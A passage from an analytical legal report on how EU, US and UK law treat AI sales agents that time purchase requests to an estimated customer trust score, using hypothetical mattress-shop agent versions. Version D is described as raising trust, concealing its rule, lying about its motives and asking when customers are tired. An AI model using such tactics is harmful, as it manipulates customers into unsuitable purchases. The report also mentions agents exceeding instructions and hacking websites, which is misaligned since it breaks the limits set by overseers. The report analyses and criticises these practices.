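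The last condition excludes most mattress sales. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans count physical, psychological and financial harm, but the harm from a bad mattress is unlikely to be significant if the customer can return it within 60 nights. If the same version D agent sold expensive loans to people in debt, it might well break the law. The AI Act is therefore a poor test of whether an agent manipulates people, because two agents could use identical tactics and only the one with the more dangerous product would break the ban.

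Intent matters less under Article 5(1)(a) than the phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests. The article applies when distortion is either the objective or the effect, and according to the guidelines, it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques nobody planned, for example from its training data or rewards. A shop couldn't escape the ban by showing that its agent discovered late-night selling by itself. In this respect the AI Act is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to Sunstein's, which requires intent.

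Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The guidelines include temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt, but exclude loneliness because anybody can be lonely, whatever their social or economic position. They add that exploiting loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulative techniques. A lonely customer who mentions a divorce therefore has to rely on that provision instead.

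Versions A, B and C are probably all lawful under Article 5 of the AI Act. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play*, by the law firm Goodwin, similarly concludes that customer service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

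One of those obligations is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to build this machine notice into any AI system that interacts directly with people, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, so an agent can't wait until after the sale to give it, as one version of the chatbot in the loan experiment did. Article 50(1) does not require a merchant, score or timing notice. The evidence on notices suggests that an agent could comply and still leave customers thinking that nobody profits from its advice.

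A shop that uses a voice agent may also have to tell customers that the system is analysing them. This duty applies to emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, including characteristics of the voice. Estimating trust from how customers sound might fit this definition, depending on whether trust counts as an emotion or an intention. Goodwin notes that the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but permissible. An agent that estimates trust from typed words uses no biometric data, so the duty does not apply, even if its estimate is more accurate.

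### The gap in the rule for platforms

The wording of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act seems to fit the problem best. It forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm.

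Article 25 has two large limits. First, it covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which store information for their users and show it to the public. A shop that sells its own mattresses on its own website isn't one, and most small platforms are exempt. Second, it doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, and the directive covers nearly everything a seller does to consumers.

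Under the second limit, Article 25 can apply more widely when a platform's agent sells to businesses, because the 2005 directive protects only consumers. A European platform that used something like SPAR, the system for selling to merchants on Alibaba's wholesale site, might face a ban on manipulation that didn't apply to its dealings with ordinary shoppers. Those shoppers would have to rely on the directive, which does not contain the word "manipulate".

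Lawyers have had no single definition of a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), the Digital Services Act mentions the term, but no official legal definition applies beyond online platforms.

### A trust score is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the trust score whatever the agent does with it. The GDPR defines profiling as using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their preferences, reliability or behaviour. A trust score fits this definition once the shop can link it to an identifiable customer, at the latest when the customer types a delivery address.

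The shop therefore needs a legal basis for the score. It might ask for consent or argue that its interest in selling outweighs the customer's interest in not being scored. When it collects customers' data, it must also tell them what it will use the data for, which comes close to requiring a notice about the score. A privacy policy that mentions only "improving your experience" would hardly explain that the shop uses remarks about a divorce to decide when to ask for money. Customers can also demand a copy of their data, including the score, so the shop cannot count on keeping it secret.

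People also have an absolute right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including any profiling connected with it. If a purchase request in a chat counts as direct marketing, which is plausible but not certain, a customer could write "stop scoring me" and keep asking about foam. The agent would then need another way to decide when to ask the customer to buy, such as the one in version A.

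The GDPR's stricter rule on automated decisions probably doesn't apply to sales requests triggered by a trust score. It covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A request that the customer can decline has a much smaller effect. The rule would be more likely to apply if a company used the same score to decide who may pay in instalments.

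The GDPR gives health data special protection, and the Court of Justice has read the category broadly enough to include what people order from an online pharmacy. The customer in the mattress chat mentioned a sore shoulder in the first message. A shop that stores this detail in a customer profile probably needs explicit consent, even under version A, which uses it only to choose a suitable mattress. Version A does fit better with the GDPR's principle that companies should hold no more data than they need, because an agent that waits until questions are answered can do without the trust score.

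### The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on it yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Act would apply 12 months after entering into force. Goodwin estimated in 2025 that it could enter into force by late 2027, so it would likely apply from late 2028.

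The Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly without national versions. It carries over the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices and adds a chapter on digital fairness. The general ban in Article 10(1) covers interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the ban borrows from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface.

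Whether the ban covers the timing of a chat message depends on what counts as an interface. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the term means the same in the new ban, the mattress agent is an interface, and choosing when to make a purchase request is part of operating it. Article 10 supports this argument because it covers "operating" interfaces as well as designing them, while a ban on design alone might cover only buttons and layouts. The shop could reply that a sentence in a conversation is sales talk, which the older rules govern, and a court would have to decide.

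The meaning of "manipulate" is more uncertain, because it could be any of those that philosophers have proposed. The word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation has to distort what people buy, as the 2005 directive requires, so hidden influence alone would not be enough. On that reading, a version C agent would be legally safe as long as it told customers every important drawback, since they would probably make the same decision without its efforts to win their trust. If courts follow Susser and colleagues and treat hidden influence as manipulation in itself, version C would be at legal risk.

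| Version | Law in force | Proposed Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: waits until the product fits and it has answered the questions | Lawful | Lawful |
| B: waits for trust without raising it | Lawful if the shop handles the score properly | Probably lawful |
| C: raises trust by truthful means | Lawful if it omits nothing material and doesn't lie about its motives | Depends on the meaning of "manipulate" |
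| D: raises trust, conceals the rule and asks when checking is least likely | Unlawful as a misleading practice and perhaps an aggressive one; banned by the AI Act only if significant harm is likely | Unlawful |

The proposal also blacklists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, citing the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the full list of banned practices has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. They include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making it seem that the highlighted option is the only one. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also mentions fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions.

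None of these rules is about waiting for trust, but an agent can break several of them in conversation. An agent that asks "So you'd rather wake up with a sore shoulder?" presents a refusal as the wrong choice, just as a button labelled "No, I like being in pain" would. A shop that removed the button and had its agent say the line instead might also break Article 29. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes that article as banning any conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter.

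The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without new legislation, so it could in principle ban purchase requests timed to a customer's tiredness if they became common. Banning the same tactic in a showroom would require new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power but think it should extend to the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also happen offline.

The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a decision the law protects. This matters for companion apps that use emotional appeals to stop users from leaving, since a user who stays longer hasn't necessarily bought anything. A regulator would no longer need to connect the appeal to a later purchase.

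### Vulnerability, profiling and purchasing agents

Article 5(3) would widen the definition of vulnerability beyond disability, age and credulity to include any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces this wording to the 2005 directive's rules on aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, whatever category they belong to.

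A customer in the middle of a divorce would have a stronger case under this wording. A customer who is tired at 11:40 p.m. probably wouldn't, because ordinary tiredness is rarely grave. Version D can therefore choose a moment when people check less but don't count as vulnerable under the law. Article 10 would still protect them, because it covers all consumers.

The articles on profiling are narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising targeted through profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if the targeting uses sensitive data such as health data. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with the same certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. An agent that uses its trust estimate to time a request for the normal price breaks neither article. One that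 offers a special discount to a distressed customer who is about to say goodnight might break Article 13 if the offer was likely to harm them.

If a recommendation in a chat counts as a targeted advertisement, Article 12 could apply to the wrong agent. It could cover an agent that suggests a softer mattress because of a customer's sore shoulder, since that uses health data, but not the version D agent, which ignores the shoulder and sells whatever is overstocked. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting recommendations that a customer has asked for.

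Both articles also state that traders needn't collect extra data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it may also make a shop that never looks for signs of distress legally safer than one that does. A trust-threshold agent already looks for such signs, and its records could help show what the shop knew.

Articles 26 and 27 concern software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš reports that if the mattress customer sent a purchasing agent to the shop instead of chatting, the agent's supplier would have to let the customer choose, at first use, whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a maximum price), or none. An agent that needs approval would have to give the price and the seller's identity first. According to the law firm Bristows, which Dolejš cites, these articles may cover simple tools that follow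 fixed rules, and they apply even if the customer approves each purchase.

The mattress shop's agent works for the seller, so these articles mostly don't apply to it. They become relevant when a service claims to shop for the customer while earning money from sellers. The legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose research the Commission used, says the aim is to prevent AI agents from becoming "double agents". *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reported Busch's warning that year that consumer law assumed a human buyer. Sellers can't exploit evening tiredness in a purchasing agent, but a customer who has chosen not to confirm any purchases won't notice if the agent picks the wrong mattress.

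### Fines

The Commission itself could investigate infringements across much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Under current law, such infringements must harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population, so a single mattress shop is an unlikely target. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

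For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 million, including €10 million from the countries concerned, the Commission could impose a fine of up to €3 million, while the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least €400,000. The four researchers quoted in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, saw the proposal as an important update whose success would depend on consistent enforcement.

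### Chatbots that act like friends

The most explicit rule on chatbots that simulate relationships is in the EU KIDS Act, a proposal the Commission published on 17 September 2026. It is separate from the proposal covered in Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, whose headline announced bans for AI chatbots. Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026) explains that providers of AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots.

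This comes closer than any current law to regulating how an agent builds trust, because it covers the relationship itself, even when everything the agent says is true. But it protects only minors, and a chatbot that only sells mattresses may be neither a companion nor a general chatbot. It would not protect a 45-year-old whose agent asks after the new baby and remembers the divorce. The version D agent could use friendship to sell to adults, subject only to the rules on unfair selling.

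Roeingh also doubts that anyone knows how to test for dependency that may emerge only over time. A ten-minute chat about buying a mattress is easier to assess, since a regulator could compare what customers bought with what suited them. An agent that talks to the same customer for months before suggesting a subscription would be hard to test for the reason Roeingh gives.

### Objections to the proposals

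Critics on the consumer side think the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much to the consumers it should protect. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, makes this objection in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but welcomes the new prohibitions. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, worries that one of the rules could become the next cookie banner and notes that some of the limits apply only to minors.

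The objection is especially strong for trust scores. A switch labelled "Don't estimate my trust" would help a customer who understands the score, but the people most likely to trust an agent are among the least likely to look for the switch. The e-book experiment also suggests that people can see a warning about persuasion and still choose much as they did before.

Other critics wanted a stronger rule on profiling. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, complains that the proposal leaves online tracking and the trade in personal data untouched. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, thinks it treats personalised advertising too gently. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but Article 12 doesn't contain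 it.

A ban on tracking could stop the shop from buying data to set a customer's starting score, but it would not stop the mattress agent from scoring what customers type. The lack of a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities matters more, because such a ban might have covered an agent that uses what it has learned about a lonely customer to decide when to ask for a sale.

Peters (2026), writing for a trade association of technology companies, objects in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* that the proposal repeats existing law just after the Commission promised to cut red tape. The proposal does largely repeat existing law for version D, which already breaks the 2005 directive when it lies about its motives and the mattress. There is less overlap for an agent that tells no lies but waits until the customer is too tired to ask about firmness. Under current law, a regulator would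 have to argue that this counts as pressure, while Article 10 would require only that it was likely to manipulate people.

Versions B and C can produce the same chat, a more practical problem that some of the demands made before the proposal would have dealt with. In its position paper, EDRi (2026) asked for companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests on systems that influence people's decisions. Researchers at the DSA Observatory (2026) wanted the law to state that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. Their rule would be clearer for a regulator to apply to version C. But without something like EDRi's logs and tests, the regulator might have only the transcript, in which an agent mentions a £30 collection fee and the customer thanks it for being honest.

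## How American and British law treats it

No US federal law sets out when a sales agent may ask for an order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and a shop breaks the law if its agent fails either one.

### Deception

The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to show that any customer was actually misled.

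Version D of the rule easily fails this test because the agent falsely claims that it is only trying to help. The FTC also treats selling a product as an implied claim that the product is fit for its purpose. It can act against sellers who state opinions they don't honestly hold, so wording a claim as an opinion, such as "I think you'd sleep well on this one", doesn't protect the shop.

Version C is harder to challenge because everything the agent says is true. However, the FTC considers the whole conversation, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An agent that volunteers the £30 collection fee but does not say that the guarantee excludes shallow dips may give a false impression, and the FTC regards information about durability and warranties as likely to be material. The FTC could therefore make the shop disclose the exclusion, but the agent could still choose its other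 remarks to raise trust.

The timing of a truthful request is even harder to challenge as deception. "Shall I order the hybrid?" means the same thing at a trust score of 0.74 as at 0.40. The FTC would have to identify a false belief that the timing creates, such as the belief that the agent isn't waiting for the customer to trust it. The FTC accepts that leaving out information isn't deceptive merely because the information would have helped consumers. It might also need evidence that buyers care about the score, such as a survey. If a shop had tested a notice about the timing and dropped it because sales fell, the test would provide that evidence.

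The start of a chat may be easier to challenge legally than the sales request at the end. The FTC has found deception where salespeople misrepresented why they were contacting a customer, and telling the truth later doesn't necessarily undo the deception. The FTC (2016) applied the same test to advertisements that look like something else. An agent that posed as an independent sleep adviser would be at risk even if it named the mattress shop before asking for the order. On the shop's own website, though, the commercial purpose is obvious.

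The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. That reason for caution doesn't apply to a mattress, which is expensive, rarely bought and hard to judge.

### Unfairness

Under American law, a practice can be unfair even if it deceives nobody. The FTC (1980) set out a test for unfairness that Congress wrote into law in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. According to an FTC history of this power, the agency misused it in the 1970s to legislate against whatever it thought offended public policy.

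Substantial injury usually means lost money, and small losses count if enough people suffer them. Suppose a version D agent sells the extra-firm mattress to 5,000 people it doesn't suit. If 4,000 of them return it and pay the £30 fee, they lose £120,000 in total. If the other 1,000 keep the £560 mattress because they think their shoulders are the problem, they lose up to £560,000 more. A regulator could reasonably call a combined loss of up to £680,000 substantial.

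The FTC doesn't ordinarily count emotional harm as injury, so a customer's resentment at having been scored for trust wouldn't qualify. If the agent sells the customer a mattress that suits them, there may be no injury at all, however it made the sale.

The hardest part of the test is whether customers could reasonably have avoided the injury. In *Orkin* (1988), a pest-control company had raised the fees on about 207,000 contracts that promised fixed fees. The federal appeals court held that consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it, or if they know how to limit the damage afterwards. The mattress customer knows it is late, can close the chat, and has 60 nights to return the mattress.

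The FTC could answer that people can't guard against a tactic they don't know about, and that someone who blames their shoulder won't think of returning the mattress. Its 1980 statement covers a seller who "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". That describes an agent that waits until a customer is tired, even though it didn't cause the tiredness. But the statement also limits the FTC's use of "undue influence" in promotion to "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury, and a polite offer late at night is far from coercive.

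In the closest precedent, the FTC charged a dance studio with finding out personal facts about prospective students to use against them, giving them a fake dancing test, and intensely pressuring them to buy lessons costing thousands of dollars, according to Quimbee's *In re Arthur Murray Studio of Washington, Inc*. The FTC adds that teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed. Like the version D agent, the studio collected personal details and used them to sell, but it also kept people from leaving. We can't tell from the case how the FTC would treat a seller who only collected and used personal details.

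| Version | Deceptive? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| A: waits until the product fits and it has answered the questions | No | No |
| B: waits for trust without raising it | Probably not | Probably not |
| C: raises trust by truthful means | If it leaves out a material drawback | Only if many customers lose money they couldn't reasonably have saved |
| D: raises trust, conceals the rule and asks when checking is least likely | Yes | Possibly, if the losses are large and hard to foresee |

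### The FTC on chatbots and trust

In *The Luring Test* (2023), FTC lawyer Michael Atleson warned that companies were interested in AI tools because the tools could tap into "unearned human trust". People may trust a chatbot because machines seem impartial, or because it uses personal pronouns and emojis. Atleson wrote that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it makes people act "contrary to their intended goals", and he was concerned about companies that steer people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not". That concern would cover an agent that learned through training to sell late at night, even if the company did not intend it.

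The post dates from an earlier period at the FTC, and staff posts aren't binding. Andrew Ferguson, the current chairman, took a narrower view of emotional harm as a commissioner. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) quotes a 2024 dissent in which he wrote that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

Under Ferguson, the FTC has returned to the subject of trust in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026) quotes the statement's central claim, that it is likely to be deceptive for a company to steer a system "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the proposal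 cites one developer's finding that people accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.

This reasoning could apply to a sales agent more easily than the 1983 statement does. A customer who asks for a mattress for a sore shoulder has set an objective, and the version D agent pursues a different one, emptying the warehouse. Even version C picks its remarks to raise a score that the customer knows nothing about. But the FTC (2026) announced the proposal as a response to hidden ideological aims, and the proposal's main target is a Colorado law on AI. Customers also expect a shop's agent to sell the shop's mattresses, so the argument would be stronger against a general assistant that secretly favoured that shop's mattresses.

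Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that clear and conspicuous disclosure could reduce a company's liability. A merchant notice might therefore be enough, although it wouldn't tell customers why the agent had mentioned the collection fee. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal and accepted them until 31 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

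### What the FTC has enforced

The FTC's biggest dark-pattern case ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their informed consent and then made it hard to cancel. The total consisted of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon also agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, but didn't admit wrongdoing.

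The practices in that case were visible on the screen. A judge can see the problem by looking at a button and counting the pages a customer must go through to cancel. But with a trust threshold, each chat may look harmless on its own.

The penalty also depended on a law about online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. Section 5 by itself doesn't allow a fine for a first violation, and the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of getting refunds in 2021. The agency can still seek refunds through a slower process if it shows that the conduct was plainly dishonest or fraudulent. A one-time mattress sale isn't a subscription, so even a clear version D case might begin with an order to stop.

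In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Later that month, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked websites, and there is no public sign that it concerns selling.

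The subpoenas do show how a regulator could obtain evidence beyond the transcript. According to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), each runs to more than 50 pages and also includes requests for marketing materials and internal documents. A similar demand to the mattress shop could produce the threshold, the trust scores and the rewards used to train the agent, which would distinguish version B from version C.

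### The complaint about Replika

The most relevant American complaint concerns Replika, a companion app made by Luka. In January 2025, three campaign groups asked the FTC to investigate it. According to Chow, they alleged that its chatbots send messages about upgrading to the paid version during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation. A bot might also send a blurred "romantic" picture and show an offer to upgrade when the user clicks on it.

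If the allegation is right, Replika makes its sales offers when users feel close to it, which is very like a trust threshold. But the timing might simply be because romantic pictures are a paid feature, in which case an offer to upgrade would appear in romantic conversations whether or not the app estimates anyone's feelings. Investigators could test this by comparing how often the offers appear in emotional and neutral chats where users ask for the same paid features.

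Other allegations would be easier to prove. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges fake testimonials and unsupported claims about Replika's therapeutic benefits, which would be ordinary deception if true. It also alleges that the app's humanlike design deceives people into unhealthy attachments, which is harder to prove because many users know they are talking to software. The offers to upgrade may be truthful, so a case about their timing would probably have to rely on unfairness and show that users lost money and couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss.

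No court or regulator has upheld these allegations about upgrades, and Luka didn't respond to Chow's requests for comment. Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the agency doesn't have to act, and it doesn't appear to have announced a case against Luka. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that Italy fined Luka €5 million for failings in data protection and age checks, not for how it sold upgrades.

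In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement. Luka wasn't one of them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* explains that the FTC can run such inquiries without an enforcement case in mind.

The FTC did sue over a related tactic that allegedly involved outright lies. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the agency accused the makers of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of making users curious with fake messages and then charging them to find out who had written. The Replika complaint tests whether a company may profit from a feeling that its product has encouraged without such a trick.

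### State law

Several states require businesses to tell people when they are talking to a machine. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot online to sell something if the seller intends both to mislead people about whether it is artificial and to deceive them about the content of its messages. A shop that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law. If it doesn't disclose the bot, the state would still have to prove both kinds of intent, which would be hard if the shop had only let customers assume they were talking to a person.

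Maine's 2025 law is easier to enforce because it applies when a chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, whatever the seller intended. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI only when a customer clearly asks, though people in licensed occupations must sometimes disclose it without being asked. None of the three laws requires notice of the score.

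Even when a notice tells customers that they are talking to a machine, the chatbot may say otherwise. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on several companion services whether they were human. One on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", and an Oscar Wilde character on Character.ai answered that it was "quite human". Role-play explains some of these answers. A notice elsewhere on the screen might satisfy the law, but a seller can't rely on a notice that its own agent contradicts.

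The American rule closest to the trust threshold is Utah's law on mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, it has barred suppliers from using what a user types to decide whether to show an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it. A similar rule for sales agents would stop the mattress agent from using a remark about a divorce to trigger a purchase request. But Utah lets suppliers use the conversation to decide when to advertise the mental health chatbot itself, so an upgrade offer like the ones alleged against Replika might still be lawful.

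California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". That would cover much of version D, even if the company had good intentions. However, the definition applies to how companies obtain consent to use personal data and handle privacy requests. A customer's agreement to the trust score is invalid if the company obtained it through a dark pattern, but the law doesn't cancel the sale of the mattress.

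The same law treats inferences about a consumer as personal information, so customers of larger companies can ask to see a trust score linked to them. No federal privacy law gives all Americans that right. In October 2025, 36 organisations asked the FTC to stop Meta from using people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising (EPIC, *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising*, 2025). They objected to the use of the conversations themselves, which trust estimates are also based on.

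New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements, adds protections for minors, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

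Both laws exempt customer service bots, so they would not normally apply to the mattress agent. But New York's exemption covers systems used solely for customer service or strictly to provide information about a company's products and services. An agent that remembers a customer's divorce, asks how they are coping and returns to the subject next week does more than that. If a shop makes its agent act like a friend to raise trust, the agent may legally count as a companion. Mills reports that another California bill, SB 300, was before the state Assembly in August 2026 and included measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence.

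State attorneys general have the broadest powers. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, so 1,000 unlawful sales could cost a shop $2.5 million. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) uses that law against OpenAI over a cyberattack by its agents. Kentucky has sued Character.ai, which has since filed for bankruptcy protection, according to Phillips. Neither case is about the timing of sales, but the laws behind them aren't limited to a particular technology.

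New York's attorney general gained a more suitable power in February 2026, when a new law extended the state's ban on deceptive practices to unfair and abusive ones. Federal law already bans abusive practices in consumer finance, including taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the customer's interests. That comes close to describing what is wrong in version D. The shop could argue that nobody reasonably relies on a mattress seller to put the customer first, but this defence would be weaker if its agent had spent ten minutes giving the customer reasons to rely on it.

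### The British Act

British law on unfair selling derives from the EU's 2005 directive. In April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations based on that directive but kept the bans on misleading and aggressive practices. British law therefore treats versions C and D much as current EU law does.

The Act defines vulnerability more broadly than the current EU directive. Besides age, health and credulity, a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, provided the trader could reasonably foresee it. A customer in the middle of a divorce could clearly qualify. A tired customer at 11:40 p.m. is a less certain case, but the shop would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable if its agent had learned when that customer stops asking questions.

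A customer's vulnerability alone doesn't make the timing unlawful. Undue influence still involves pressure, as it does in EU law, and a friendly offer may not apply enough. The regulator could instead argue that exploiting tiredness falls short of professional diligence, the standard of skill, care and good faith that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader. It wouldn't have to prove a lie or pressure, so this is probably the best argument against a truthful agent that times its requests to a customer's weak moments. No British court seems to have decided such a case.

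The biggest change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, where it used to have to go to court. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. For a mattress shop with a turnover of £2 million, the maximum is £300,000. The FTC, by contrast, couldn't fine such a shop for a first violation of Section 5.

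So far, the CMA has pursued tactics that customers can see. In 2024, before the new powers took effect, the mattress company Simba Sleep promised the CMA that its discounts would be genuine. In November 2025, the CMA opened its first cases under the Act, against eight companies, over practices such as added fees and misleading countdown clocks. An investigator can check a countdown clock by waiting for it to reach zero, but can't check a trust threshold this way because it doesn't appear on the screen.

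The CMA's 2026 guidance on AI agents makes businesses responsible for what their agents do, just as they are for their employees, even if another company supplied the software. The mattress shop can't blame its supplier when the agent recommends an extra-firm mattress for a sore shoulder. The shop would need to know how the agent determines when to ask for a sale, including any tendencies that come from its training.

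## Building and checking a rule that respects the customer

A shop that is responsible for when its agent asks for a sale could start by changing the payoffs. The threshold equation includes only the shop's gains and losses, so an obvious fix is to add the customer's losses. This prevents some bad sales, but the agent will still sell the wrong mattress to customers who trust it enough.

### Why a price on harm isn't enough

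Keep the earlier payoffs of 100 for a sale and −20 for a refusal, and suppose that an unsuitable mattress costs its buyer 60. If f is the probability that the mattress fits, asking is worth

100s − 20(1 − s) − 60(1 − f)s,

where s is the chance of a sale, still 0.05 + 0.35p. Asking pays once s exceeds 20/(60 + 60f). The table gives the trust estimate at which that happens, both for an ordinary mattress worth 100 to the shop and for the overstocked extra-firm one worth 150.

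| Chance that the mattress fits | Threshold if a sale earns 100 | Threshold if a sale earns 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.38 |

When an ordinary mattress certainly doesn't fit, the threshold rises only to 0.81. The agent stops offering the mattress to wary customers but still offers it to those who trust the agent most, who are also the least likely to check. For the extra-firm mattress, a trust estimate of 0.38 is enough.

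A larger charge would stop these sales. With a charge of 70, the agent would never gain by offering an ordinary mattress that certainly doesn't fit, but the extra-firm one would need a charge of 120. The shop would have to raise the charge whenever a mattress became more profitable. It would also have to know how much harm its mattresses do, and customers don't report harm when they blame their shoulders for bad nights.

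A price also lets trust make up for missing information. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the mattress fits, it can justify a request by asking another question or by waiting for trust to reach 0.49.

Under a hard constraint, the agent makes no purchase request until it has established that the product fits, whatever the trust estimate or the profit. It checks the side sleeping, the sore shoulder, the partner's weight and the £600 budget against the shop's product records. If it lacks the information for a check, it asks a question, and if no product passes, it tells the customer so.

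The constraint prevents some good sales. Suppose the shop requires a 90% chance that the mattress will suit the customer, and the agent estimates a 70% chance for each of 100 customers. It holds back all 100 sales requests, although the mattress would suit about 70 of those people. Asking another question may resolve the uncertainty, but some customers will leave first.

Tannenbaum proposes a similar objective in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*. The agent should maximise

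E[qualified progress] − λ × E[action misrepresentation]

subject to

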